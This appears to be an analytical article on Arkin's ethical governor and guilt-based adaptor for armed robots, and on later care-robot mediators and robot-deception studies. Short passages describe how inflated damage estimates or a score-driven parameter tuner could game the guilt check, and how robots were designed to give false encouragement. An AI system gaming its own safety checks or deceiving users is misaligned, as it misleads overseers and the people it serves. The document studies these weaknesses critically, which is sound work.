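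The factor for military necessity makes a larger difference. The designers set it at 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. If the rotorcraft made the same mistake repeatedly, the total would rise as follows:

| Military necessity | After one strike | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (a = 1) | 77 | 154 | – |
| Medium (a = 0.75) | 57.75 | 115.5 | – |
| High (a = 0.5) | 38.5 | 77 | 115.5 |

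On an important mission, the robot could make this mistake three times before losing all its weapons. That is, it could do 200 units of weighted harm instead of 100. Arkin and colleagues intend this because they consider significant collateral damage acceptable on high-priority missions.

The discount seems hard to justify for unexpected harm. The governor already accounts for military necessity by tolerating more damage when the target is important. The two heaviest terms that civilians can trigger are meant to count only harm beyond that limit, so multiplying them by 0.5 counts the mission's importance twice. A bad estimate is also equally strong evidence of a faulty estimator whether the mission is important or minor. Operators can already override the adaptor, and someone then has to take responsibility for the decision. This addresses the objection a commander might raise that disarming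 the robot has worse consequences when the mission is important.

The definition of excess harm leaves even more room for interpretation. Excess civilian casualties are those beyond the number that the target's military necessity allows. If that number had been zero, the two deaths in the example would have counted as 2, but the example enters 1, for one step of underestimation. Entering 2 gives 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25, so a single strike would nearly have disarmed the robot.

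Taking the word "allows" literally could have the opposite effect. The table in the governor's prototype permits medium damage at the middle level of necessity, and the damage here was low. If the same table applied to this target, neither the deaths nor the damage to the building would exceed the limit, and the strike would add only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The example avoids this by measuring excess against the robot's estimate rather than the governor's limit. The estimate can be far below the limit, because the governor approves any strike whose estimated damage is within the limit, including one expected to do no damage. Two civilian deaths could therefore add anything from 1.5 to 95.25, depending on how a programmer interprets the wording.

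Friendly casualties have infinite weight, so one dead or wounded soldier on the robot's own side disables every weapon, however important the mission. A civilian casualty has a weight of 1, so without the larger penalty for excess casualties, it would take 134 of them to disable every weapon on a medium mission. A friendly casualty and two civilian deaths where the robot predicted none both probably mean that something has gone badly wrong, yet the civilian deaths disable only the robot's largest bombs.

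### Why does guilt never fall during a mission?

Human guilt usually eases with time or once the person has put things right. Arkin and colleagues mention a psychological model like this, in which a guilty person wants less contact with the person they wronged until there is a chance to repair the harm, and then wants more. They instead based the adaptor on Smits and De Boeck's model and only let the guilt total rise, because they wanted the robot to become steadily less destructive when outcomes were uncertain or differed from its predictions.

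The best reason for this is that a robot in the field can't reliably tell whether the cause of a mistake has gone away. Suppose it bombs a building it wrongly classified as empty. If its next three strikes harm nobody, its estimates may have been right, or those buildings may just have been empty. If the total decayed, the robot would get its bombs back in both cases. A review might reveal the cause of the mistake, such as a map that was a year old.

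The disadvantage is that the total doesn't depend on how often the robot estimates harm correctly. On a medium mission, each one-step underestimate of damage to buildings adds 18.75, so the sixth disables every weapon. This happens whether the robot has made six strikes or six hundred, although in the second case it is probably estimating rather well. The proportion of bad estimates would be a better measure for detecting a faulty estimator, while a running total is better for limiting how much unexpected harm one robot can do before people investigate. The adaptor seems to suit the second purpose, which makes it even odder that the limit doubles on important missions.

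### Is "guilt" the right word?

The adaptor models guilt rather than shame because, in Arkin's distinction, guilt concerns a particular act and shame concerns the whole agent. The amount that each strike adds fits this reason, since it concerns that strike. The running total fits less well, because it doesn't record which strikes contributed to it or what went wrong in them. Once the total passes the maximum, the robot may not fire at anything, including targets quite unlike those it misjudged, which is closer to shame. A variable modelled more strictly on guilt would restrict only the kind of act that went wrong, for example by forbidding strikes near buildings but still allowing them in open country. The planned review might have produced rules like that.

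Compassion would have led to a different design, because it responds to suffering regardless of who caused it or whether anyone predicted it. The people in the taxi would therefore count. Arkin hoped to add compassion and other emotions later for robots that care for children or the elderly. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on how robots can reconcile the differing results of alternative ethical frameworks, in which moral emotions have a larger part.

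A footnote to the 2012 paper says that the variable involves no feeling, but other descriptions are less careful. Georgia Tech's *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* (2009) presents the adaptor as "modeled on human feelings of guilt". Arkin's laboratory calls the whole project "an artificial conscience", and Arkin says in his final report to the Army that the demonstration altered behaviour "based on emotional state". A reader who saw only these descriptions could easily expect a robot that regrets what it has done.

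One defence is that roboticists use words for emotions in a technical sense. Arkin's working definition, offered with the caveat that "this is a roboticist speaking", is that emotions modulate an agent's existing behaviours and support its survival in a complex world. The guilt variable meets the first half of this definition, because it changes how the robot pursues a task it already has. It does not meet the second half, because losing its weapons may benefit the people the robot might have hit but is unlikely to help the robot survive.

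The disclaimer is also in some tension with one of the arguments for using emotions. Arkin quotes Allen and colleagues, who suggest that a truly ethical agent may need emotions at some level, because recent work treats emotional input as essential to rational behaviour. As the footnote makes clear, the adaptor does not make the agent feel anything, so the argument supports it only if "emotion" means any signal that changes behaviour after harm. A counter labelled "excess damage" would also fit that definition, so the argument gives no particular reason to call the variable guilt.

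Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, propose that a robot's morality should rest on internal values that arise from its own body, and that its moral principles should develop through its dealings with the environment and other agents. The guilt variable falls short of that standard because it is only a setting that someone entered before take-off. For a weapon, this is arguably an advantage, since an army can read and change the setting, and few people would want an armed aircraft to work out its moral principles by experience.

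Sharkey's complaint about wishful mnemonics applies more strongly here than to the governor. If we renamed the guilt variable "excess harm", every formula would work as before. The new name would also be clearer for operators, who can see the guilt calculation on the prototype's screen. After a strike that killed the people in the taxi as predicted, the guilt would not have risen, and an operator could take this to mean that nobody had done anything wrong. An excess harm of 0 would mean only that the damage was no worse than expected.

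## What does each part do that the other cannot?

The governor can stop a harmful action before it happens if it predicts the harm or has a prohibition that covers the action. The adaptor can respond to harm the governor failed to predict, but only after someone has suffered it.

In Arkin's design, the governor and the adaptor both use the damage estimate. The governor compares it with the damage limit for the target before a strike, and the adaptor compares it with the observed damage afterwards. When the adaptor disables a class of weapon, the governor no longer considers that class in its search for an acceptable strike. Once no weapons remain, the governor cannot approve any strike. The prohibitions, obligations and damage limits stay the same throughout.

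### What happens when the estimate is wrong?

Suppose a strike would actually injure four civilians, the limit for the target is five, and the adaptor's tolerance for extra casualties is zero. These numbers are illustrative and simpler than the prototype's damage categories.

| Injuries predicted | Injuries observed | Governor | Adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Allows the strike | Adds guilt |
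| 4 | 4 | Allows the strike | Adds nothing |
| 5 | 4 | Allows the strike | Adds nothing |
| 6 | No strike | Blocks the strike | Has nothing to compare |
| 0 | 0 (the robot misses them) | Allows the strike | Adds nothing |

An estimate that is too low lets the harm through, but it also exposes the mistake. The adaptor was designed for this case.

An estimate that is too high can do two things. If it exceeds the limit, the governor blocks a strike that its own norms would have permitted. The robot never discovers this mistake, because a strike that did not happen has no result. If the estimate stays within the limit, the strike goes ahead and the estimate hides some of the harm. With a prediction of five, a fifth injury would have added no guilt either. In general, harm escapes both parts when

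d ≤ d̂ + t and d̂ ≤ L

where d is the observed damage, d̂ the estimate, t the adaptor's tolerance and L the governor's limit. The most harm that can escape is therefore L + t, and this happens when the estimate equals the limit.

A robot would accumulate the least guilt if it always predicted the largest damage that the governor accepts. Nobody has proposed this, but a manufacturer whose robots kept losing the use of their weapons would have a motive to raise the estimates slightly. The adaptor would not reveal the problem, because it reacts only to underestimates, but checking whether the predictions are right on average would.

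Neither part can respond to harm that the robot's perception misses. Cameras that cannot see people in a cellar before a strike will probably miss them afterward too. Misidentification has the same effect. If the robot mistook a wedding party for a gathering of soldiers, it would count the dead as enemy casualties both when predicting the harm and when assessing it afterward, so the guilt total would not rise.

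Human sources of information, such as the ground forces who found the two dead civilians in the demonstration, are especially valuable. An operator's criticism adds guilt without comparing the harm with the estimate, so the adaptor can respond to harm that a high estimate would have hidden.

### How much harm could the adaptor prevent?

A rough example assumes that the governor approves 20 strikes, each with a 0.2 chance of causing unforeseen harm. Each harmful strike adds 57.75 to the guilt total, as the first strike did in the demonstration, and the robot loses all its weapons when the total reaches 100. Only the 57.75 and the 100 come from Arkin's group. The example ignores the lower thresholds at which the robot loses particular weapons.

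Without the adaptor, the expected number of harmful strikes is 20 × 0.2 = 4. With it, the second harmful strike takes the total past 100, so there is never a third. If the strikes are independent and the risk stays constant, then:

- chance of no harmful strikes in 20: 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012
- chance of exactly one: 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.058
- expected number with the adaptor: 0.058 + 2 × (1 − 0.012 − 0.058) ≈ 1.92

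The adaptor prevents about half the harm by stopping about half the strikes. With it, the robot carries out 9.6 strikes on average (1.92 ÷ 0.2), and one in five is still harmful. The adaptor stops about 8.3 harmless strikes along with 2.1 harmful ones. Ordering the robot back to base after about ten strikes would have prevented about as much harm.

The adaptor looks much better if some robots are more dangerous than others. Suppose half of them carry an outdated map and have a 0.35 chance of causing harm with each strike, while the rest have a 0.05 chance. The average risk is still 0.2, but the adaptor now stops the robots with the outdated map after an average of 5.7 strikes, while the others complete an average of 18.1 of their 20.

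| | Harmful strikes per robot | All strikes per robot | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptor | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Adaptor, same risk for every robot | 1.92 | 9.6 | 20% |
| Adaptor, half the robots with a bad map | 1.45 | 11.9 | 12% |
| Adaptor, same risk, but only half the harm comes to light | 2.97 | 14.9 | 20% |

A fixed norm could not have made this distinction unless somebody already knew which maps were out of date. The adaptor is therefore most useful when harmful strikes share a cause, which is also when the assumption of independence fails, and least useful when they happen by chance. Its benefit also depends on finding the victims. In the last row, where half the harmful strikes go unnoticed, the adaptor prevents only about a quarter of the harm.

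The risk in a real mission would probably also change, because the rotorcraft loses its bombs before its smaller weapons. Measuring the size of the effect would require an experiment that runs the same governor with and without the adaptor.

### Does the adaptor learn?

Arkin and colleagues intended the adaptor to provide "an adaptive learning function" for a robot that acts in error. Arkin says its purpose is to make the events that caused guilt less likely to recur. In the illustration, they recur less often only because the robot acts less often. If the review after the mission changed nothing, the robot would set out again with the same map, estimator and constraints, and would be just as likely to repeat the mistake.

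The adaptor works more as a safety cutoff than as a way of learning. It limits further harm and alerts people to a problem, but it doesn't correct the fault that caused the harm.

The planned review would have been one way for the system to learn. Arkin's group also proposed setting the adaptor's many parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its settings by trial and error to raise a score. As of 2012, they had built neither. (They also suggested choosing the values by running simulations.)

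If the program earned a higher score for less guilt, it could raise its score by lowering the weights on civilian casualties or raising the guilt threshold, without making anyone safer. The score would have to measure actual harm, including harm that the robot's sensors miss. That is feasible in a simulation, where the programmer knows where every civilian is, but much harder in a war.

Even well-chosen parameters would only improve the decision about when to disarm. To make better predictions, the robot would have to correct its estimator. The adaptor already calculates the error in each prediction, d − d̂, which this correction requires, but uses it only to calculate guilt. If the robot has underestimated damage to buildings by one step in most of its strikes, the estimator could add a step to its future predictions, and the governor would then block more of the dangerous strikes in advance.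 Correcting the estimator seems more promising to try first than tuning the guilt formula, partly because it leaves the norms unchanged.

### Should experience change the norms?

The planned review would add constraints as well as correct estimates. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan accept this under certain conditions. The changes must take the form of explicit constraints that people can inspect. The system must explain them to the operator before the next mission, and no learned change may take effect during a mission. Arkin and his colleagues do not advocate "subsymbolic" learning in any of the ethical components. This includes methods such as neural networks, which store what they learn as numbers that nobody can read as rules.

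Their conditions respond to an argument Matthias made in 2004, well before he criticized the governor. He argued that an operator cannot predict what a learning machine will do, and that it is unjust to hold people responsible for actions they could not sufficiently control. But he allowed an exception, which Arkin and colleagues rely on, for machines that store facts and rules as symbols, because people can still check and correct those facts and rules.

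The main reason to let experience change the norms is that programmers will leave things out. If they forget a prohibition, a governor with fixed norms will allow the kind of attack it should have forbidden every time. The adaptor may eventually disarm the robot, but the next robot will lack the same prohibition.

One bad outcome rarely shows which norm was missing. After the rotorcraft's first strike, reviewers could forbid guided bombs in that kill zone, which might be too narrow to prevent the next mistake. They could forbid these bombs within 300 metres of any building, which might rule out most of a town. Or they could add no prohibition, if the cause was an outdated map. People who investigate the strike may be able to tell which of these is right, but a program that has only the guilt total cannot. Some norms should not depend on outcomes at all. For example, the ban on shooting people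 who have surrendered would still be right if every mission that followed it went badly.

It also matters whether a change makes the robot more or less likely to fire. A new prohibition can only make it fire less often, since one true prohibition is enough to stop an attack. A new obligation, or the removal of a prohibition, can cause deaths that the old constraints would have prevented. It seems reasonable to let a review add prohibitions fairly easily and to require the two-key permission for anything that loosens the constraints, though some later designs by other groups let norms change more freely. But prohibitions would accumulate over the years, and officers who find the robot too cautious may start to overrule it.

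### What does the responsibility advisor do?

The responsibility advisor handles these overrides, and it also decides who may send the robot out in the first place. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan had partly implemented it in MissionLab by 2009. Before a mission, the operator goes through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and the system checks these against a military database (a stand-in server in the prototype).
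2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The system shows each obligation in plain language, one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept each one.
4. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

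The group tested this with an experimenter who played a naive user in two scenarios. One was the funeral in the cemetery, based on a 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb such a gathering. The other was based on a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three men planting a bomb, and the pilot is then told to kill the one who is only wounded. The advisor displayed the relevant constraints in both scenarios. This shows that the software worked, but not that reading the constraints changes what anyone does. The group said that further experiments would compare users who received the advice with users who did not.

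Operators can override the governor to stop an attack or to force one that it has blocked. One person can stop an attack immediately and without explanation, using what Arkin described to Communications of the ACM as a "big red button". Forcing an attack requires separate authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off every prohibition the attack would violate. The system then reports the override to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks.

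Arkin and colleagues justify the second kind of override with Walzer's view that a commander may break the laws of war only when facing an "imminent catastrophe", and must then bear the guilt for it. But they generally advise against using it, and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out of the design so that the robot can only err by not firing. Leaving it out is probably better, because an army facing a real catastrophe will usually have other weapons, and an override that removes the laws of war would also be available when there is no catastrophe.

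The way the prototype combines the two overrides also has a flaw. It uses an "exclusive or", which reverses the governor's verdict:

| Governor's verdict | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| May fire | Off | Can fire |
| May fire | On | Cannot fire |

Suppose the governor has approved an attack on a convoy and the operator uses the override to stop it. A moment later the convoy drives past a hospital, and the governor changes its verdict to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the robot can fire, although the operator has stopped the attack and the governor has forbidden it. The two-key check might prevent this if the software repeated it whenever the verdict changed. A separate stop signal that always takes precedence would be simpler and safer.

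Operators who override the adaptor have to submit to an external review, and they need different knowledge from those who override the governor. An operator who overrides the governor may know something that the robot does not, for example that the "cemetery" on its map is now a car park. An operator who rearms a robot after the adaptor has disarmed it needs to know why the robot's predictions failed, and nobody may have found that out while the mission is still under way.

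### Who is responsible when the robot makes a mistake?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a possible war crime, and it would be unjust to blame the commanding officer for what the robot did. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan reply that people can solve this problem by explicitly accepting responsibility at every stage. When an operator forces an attack, they argue, the robot becomes an extension of the soldier and the operator takes full responsibility. This part of the reply is convincing because the operator has read the prohibitions and chosen to violate them.

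Public opinion is less settled about who is to blame for unintended harm. In the survey for Arkin's final report to the Army, respondents blamed robots less than any human party, but 40% held an autonomous robot responsible for its lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent. They blamed the designer 31% less when a soldier controlled the robot than when it acted autonomously.

The adaptor deals mainly with approved strikes that do more damage than the robot predicted. An operator who has accepted every obligation on the screen still cannot know that the damage estimator is unreliable. Arkin and colleagues say that responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded the robot. They require the commander, anyone who overrides the robot, and the people who write the constraints and translate them into code to accept responsibility. But they don't require this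 of the maker of the damage estimator.

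## How were these designs carried over to care and household robots?

*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes a governor for a robot that watches a person with early Parkinson's disease and their caregiver, and steps in when their conversation goes wrong. Arkin's group also planned to extend the adaptor from guilt to empathy and shame, so that the robot could respond before anyone started shouting.

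### Why might a patient need a mediator?

Parkinson's disease gradually reduces a person's control over movement, including in the face. It can cause "facial masking", a blank expression that no longer shows what the person feels. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen explain in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots* how this leads to stigma. Slack lips and an unbroken stare make someone look cold, apathetic or incompetent, whatever their real mood. Patients can still describe their feelings accurately, but listeners often ignore the words when the face doesn't match them. Even a genuine smile can look false, because the muscles that crinkle the eyes hardly move.

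Health professionals make the same mistake too. A therapist who thinks a patient is withdrawn may ask different questions and get withdrawn answers that seem to confirm the first impression. Arkin and colleagues cite a study in which people with Parkinson's communicated more positively when interviewers asked what had been satisfying in the past week rather than what had been difficult.

The intervening governor acts when the patient is already shouting, has gone silent or is starting to leave. It does not help earlier, as a robot could, by prompting the therapist to ask the better question or by supplying information about the patient's mood that their face no longer shows.

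### What does the intervening governor watch for?

Shim and Arkin kept the evidence generator, the blackboard and the interpreter from the military prototype. The main change is in the output. The original governor could only grant or withhold permission to fire, whereas a mediator needs several things to say and do, so each rule now names the response it triggers. There are four prohibitions and two obligations:

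| Rule | Evidence that makes it fire | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for too long | Calm the patient |
| No foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of foul words | Calm the patient |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, with more than an "uh-huh" | Calm the patient |
| No withdrawal | The patient's voice stays below a set volume for too long | Draw the patient in |
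| Stay until the end | The seat sensor detects nobody for too long | Call the patient back |
| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a known risk to the patient or caregiver | Stop the activity |

Suppose a man is sorting his pills for the week with his wife's help, and he shouts at her when she points out a mistake. The numbers below are illustrative, because Shim and Arkin planned to set the thresholds by experiment.

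1. During the first few minutes, the system measured the average volume of the man's voice, which was 60 decibels. It counts anything over 70 as raised.
2. He shouts at 75 decibels for five seconds. The evidence generator marks two statements on the blackboard as true: his voice is over the threshold, and it has been there too long.
3. The rule interpreter finds that both conditions of the yelling rule hold, so the rule fires.
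4. The rule points to a set of responses for anger. It contains two remarks ("Oh, are you upset little bit?" and "Let's calm down now"), a turn of the head towards the patient and a hand gesture. The robot picks one remark and one movement at random.
5. If the man goes on shouting, the system records that the response failed and does not repeat it.

If several rules apply at once, the robot follows an order of priority set by an expert, with safety first. It makes only one remark at a time, but it can add gestures from a lower-priority response if they don't need the same motors.

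The robot in this example would speak to the husband even if his wife had been mocking him. Five of the six rules apply only to the patient's behavior, so a caregiver who yells, swears or interrupts breaks none of them. Arkin told Robohub in 2017 that the governor responds when "a patient or a care giver" starts to yell, but the rules published in 2015 cover only the patient's yelling. This is a serious gap because the stigma begins when the caregiver misreads the patient, yet the rules mostly correct the patient, whom the project set out to protect.

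The source of the rules may partly explain this. In the interview, Arkin said they were based on occupational therapy guides. That fits the rules about withdrawal and leaving, which draw on work about rapport between therapists and patients. But the anger rules come from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse and from general advice on controlling anger and handling angry patients. An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's reviewed the rules and warned that the robot's responses should not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised them, but one of the remarks for a quiet patient, "Could you please answer those questions?", still sounds like a reprimand.

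Another problem with the rule against withdrawal is that Parkinson's disease often weakens the voice, so the system could mistake a symptom for reluctance to talk. The robot would then misread the patient much as the caregiver does. Measuring the quiet threshold against the patient's own voice, as the yelling rule does, would help.

### Is it still a governor?

The military governor checks what the robot proposes to do, whereas the intervening governor checks what people do and generates the robot's action itself. No other component checks whether that action is a good idea. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, count the intervening governor as a step towards "proactivity" because it starts an action for ethical reasons, while most of the systems in their survey could only veto or rank plans that came from elsewhere.

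The change also alters the effects of the system's mistakes. In the military design, a false alarm made the robot hold fire. The care robot stays silent by default, so if a rule is missing, two people sort out their quarrel as they would have without the robot. A false alarm is worse, because the robot tells an adult to calm down when he was only raising his voice over a noisy kettle.

### What did the user study test?

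In *An intervening ethical governor for a robot mediator in patient-caregiver relationship*, Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti (2017) reported that they had implemented and evaluated the governor. According to the project's web summary, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they put it on a humanoid robot and recorded simulations of several situations that called for the robot to intervene. They then showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate.

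Arkin gave Robohub a slightly different account while the tests were under way. He put the lower age limit at 50 and said the group was recording people's reactions and using questionnaires before and after the sessions. In both accounts, the participants were older people in general, not Parkinson's patients. This was a retreat from the 2015 plan to show the videos to patients and caregivers.

According to the web summary, the interviews produced feedback for improving the rules and behaviours. The summary does not include the number of participants or any of their answers, so it is unclear whether they approved of the robot.

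Even unanimous approval of the videos would not have shown whether the robot improved the relationship between patient and caregiver, which was the project's aim. Watching a robot tell a stranger to calm down is very different from being told to calm down oneself, in front of one's wife. Staged scenes also give little indication of how often the robot would interrupt at the wrong moment in an ordinary kitchen. Testing its effect on the relationship would require comparing couples with and without the robot over several weeks, with patients reporting privately whether they felt respected.

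The wider project did involve patients at an earlier stage. In *Reactions of People with Parkinson's Disease to a Robot Interviewer*, Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen (2014) asked people with the disease for their opinions after they had discussed their health with a robot and with a human. The study was a first step towards learning whether patients would accept robots in their treatment at all. It did not test a robot that intervenes in a quarrel.

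### How would the robot detect a lack of empathy?

The governor was meant for extreme situations, and the adaptor for subtler ones. *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes a patient as losing dignity when he feels shame or embarrassment and his caregiver does not respond with enough empathy. The robot would estimate the patient's shame or embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy, and use body language when the gap between them became too wide. For example, if the patient drops his tablets and his wife, who is caring for him, sees no distress in his face and carries on talking, the robot might turn towards him and lower its head.

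One can write the condition as

S − E > t

where S is the patient's estimated shame, E is the caregiver's estimated empathy, and t is the largest gap the robot tolerates. The subtraction only makes sense if both estimates use the same scale, which is difficult for two different feelings in two different people.

Estimating S is harder still, because the patient's face looks as blank on the robot's camera as it does to the caregiver. *Towards a Robot Computational Model to Preserve Dignity in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2015) sets out the basis for a model that computes the patient's shame, for use in a robot that responds when it recognises norm violations in the conversation. Inferring shame from events avoids the need to read the face, but it suggests what would embarrass a typical patient, and some people hardly mind an interruption that would humiliate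 others. Patients can report their feelings accurately, so asking each of them beforehand what embarrasses them would probably work better.

For empathy, Arkin and colleagues proposed reusing the guilt formula:

Empathy = a(β − θ)

Here β is how strongly the situation calls for empathy, θ is the robot's threshold, and a is how necessary an empathic response is. They called this a first approximation. It has even less psychological support than the guilt variable, which came from a model of guilt in teenagers, because the proposal offers no comparable data on empathy. The formula gives how much empathy the robot should express but does not estimate what the caregiver feels, so detecting the gap requires a separate model.

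This adaptor would work differently from the military one. The guilt variable could only rise during a mission, but the shame and empathy variables would also have to fall, or the robot would keep comforting a patient who had already recovered. These two variables also represent the feelings of two people, whether or not the robot caused them. If the robot humiliated the patient with a clumsy remark, nothing in the published formula would make it more cautious afterwards. The closest equivalent to the original adaptor is the governor's record of failed responses.

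The parts of the care project reached different stages:

| Part | Stage |
|---|---|
| Six rules with responses | Published in 2015 after an expert's review |
| Governor on a humanoid robot | Built by 2017 and filmed in simulated situations |
| Model of the patient's shame | Basis published in 2015 |
| Adaptor with empathy, shame and embarrassment | Planned at the start of the project; Arkin said in 2017 that the group had extended it |
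| Tests with Parkinson's patients | Planned for the last year of the grant |

Pettinati and Arkin (2018) continued the work on emotional states in *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*. They introduced a model for finding problems in the relationship between patient and caregiver, and a mechanism for choosing an intervention. The model depends on the estimates that go into it, and only tests with real patients could show whether those estimates are accurate.

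### Can emotions choose between ethical theories?

Arkin's next project gave moral emotions a larger role. He worked on it with Jason Borenstein of Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy and Alan Wagner, who was by then at Penn State. Penn State's *Do the Right Thing* gives the project's dates as February 2019 to January 2024 and lists $400,000 in funding from the National Science Foundation.

The project started from philosophers' disagreement about which moral theory is correct. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* (2019) proposes avoiding this dispute by using several theories to recommend actions and moral emotions to choose between the recommendations when they differ. The first three theories were utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and W. D. Ross's theory. Kantians treat some duties, such as not lying, as absolute. Ross held that there are several duties, any of which can give way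 to a more important one in a particular case.

Arkin and colleagues chose two settings in which a robot might deceive a person for that person's benefit. In one, it plays a game with a child and can lose on purpose. In the other, it helps an older adult practise sorting pills and can give false encouragement so that she doesn't give up. The group planned to use the humanoid robots Pepper, Nao and Milo.

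They planned to describe situations to people, record what each theory would recommend, and store the answers as cases, rather than program the theories directly. Ethics experts would apply the theories, while members of the public would say what they thought was right, which the project calls "folk morality". In a new situation, the robot would look up similar cases, and an arbiter would choose among the recommendations based on the situation and the emotional state of those involved.

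The 2019 plan is unclear about whose emotions should guide the robot, referring in one place to the robot's moral emotional state and in another to that of the people. A robot that follows the child's feelings can respond to her disappointment at losing, but if it follows its own variables, the outcome depends on settings the designers entered.

### What did people say about deception?

*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports an early 2020 survey of 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts. The survey compared two situations in which everyone was frustrated. In the first, the adult and the child had each made one mistake. In the second, the adult had got half of the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row.

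The survey tested whether people's willingness to deceive differed between the pills and the game. These are the p-values, where a value below 0.05 counts as a significant difference:

| Basis for the answer | One mistake | Serious difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Folk morality | 0.055 | under 0.0001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
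| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.008 |

Where the difference was significant, people were more reluctant to deceive the older adult about the pills than the child about the game. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because mistakes with medicine can have serious consequences.

The expert results rest on very few people. The test (McNemar's) counts only those who gave different answers for the two settings. If all n of them lean the same way, the exact p-value is

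p = 2 × (½)ⁿ

Six experts who all agree give a p-value of 0.031 and five give 0.063, so a result from five or fewer can never be significant. The ethics of care result in the first column therefore comes from six experts who all leaned the same way. The virtue ethics result in that column could come from four who all agreed or from seven who split six to one. The theories may differ less than the table suggests. There are also twelve tests, and a standard correction (dividing 0.05 by 12) lowers the significance threshold to about 0.004. Only the second-column results for folk morality, utilitarianism and the ethics of care fall below it.

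The settings differ in more than risk. One person is old and the other is a child, and losing a game on purpose is a more familiar kindness than praising a badly sorted pillbox. A better comparison would change only the danger, for example by asking about praising the same person for badly sorting sweets instead of pills.

### Was the emotional part built?

The 2022 design still lacked the main idea, using emotions to choose between ethical theories. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, describes a robot whose ethical framework someone selects in advance. The robot classifies the user's performance as acceptable or poor and her mood as calm or frustrated, then finds the matching case. Her mood can therefore affect what the robot does within a framework, but not which framework it uses. The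 researchers list moral emotions such as guilt and empathy as a future extension. They were still implementing the architecture and had not yet tested it on physical robots. Penn State records the project as finished, but its page describes the aims and reports no results.

In the 2022 version, each case stores a probability of deceiving, taken from the survey, and the robot uses it to choose at random whether to deceive. If 30% of respondents had approved of false encouragement, the robot would give it about 30% of the time in that situation, even though no respondent recommended doing so. Following the majority would be more consistent, and a robot applying a theory that forbids lying should never lie just because a few experts interpreted the theory differently.

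In the published illustration, an older adult has just made a mistake, but her performance is acceptable and she is calm. The robot, using the utilitarian cases, happens to choose deception and gives false encouragement with a happy gesture. She is not frustrated, so the lie has little purpose. A governor could prevent the most dangerous version of this by forbidding the robot to approve a wrongly filled pillbox that someone is going to use, but the 2022 architecture has no such final check.

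Letting emotions decide between the ethical theories might make the robot more humane, since people respond differently to someone who is upset. But distress is a reason to comfort a person, not evidence that lying to her is right. If frustration pushed the robot towards the theory that permits deception, it would lie most to the people who were struggling most, and they couldn't know which praise to believe.

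### Who decides how two people should treat each other?

The intervening governor takes its norms from clinical manuals and an expert, since no treaty like the Geneva Conventions covers how a husband with Parkinson's should speak to his wife. Neither the patient nor the caregiver has a say in these norms. Some couples swear at each other affectionately, and a governor with a limit on foul words would classify this as a breakdown in their relationship.

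Obligations changed considerably in the move to the home. In the military design, an obligation told the robot what it must do, but the home robot's rule about staying places a duty on the patient, who must not leave his seat until the session ends. Yet Arkin and colleagues list encroachment on autonomy among the threats to dignity, and an adult is normally free to walk out of a conversation. It seems acceptable for the robot to call him back once, in case he has misunderstood, but not to follow him with "Let's go back to together!", one of its programmed remarks.

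Dennis and Fisher suggest a more respectful approach in a different example. A robot in a smoker's home could check that she knows the risks and, if she does, let her smoke without interfering again. This approach would suit most of the rules about manners. The robot could ask the couple beforehand which behaviour they want help with, mention it once when it happens, and drop the matter if they tell it to. Safety is different when one person endangers the other, because the person in danger may not have agreed to the risk.

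Potential users disagree about robots of this kind. In *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People*, Draper and Sorell (2014) presented potential users in France, the UK and the Netherlands with a robot programmed to change an older person's rude behaviour, and some rejected the idea outright. This disagreement makes a single set of default rules hard to defend, even if most people would accept them.

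The robot also intrudes on privacy. To enforce six rules, it has to listen to every word, film the room, monitor the chair and consult medical records. Shim and Arkin promise secure storage, but that does not address how it affects a couple to know that a machine is counting their swear words. The robot could intrude less by running only during agreed sessions, such as the weekly pill sorting, and deleting the recordings afterwards.

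Consent is also difficult, because a patient who depends on his wife may not feel able to refuse a robot she wants. At a minimum, each of them should be able to switch it off, and the rules should apply equally to both. Arkin told Robohub that the same approach might eventually help parents and teenagers in conflict, or couples in marriage counselling. A teenager would have even less say than the patient, since the parents would probably buy the robot and choose its rules.

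## How does a governor weigh several kinds of ethical evidence?

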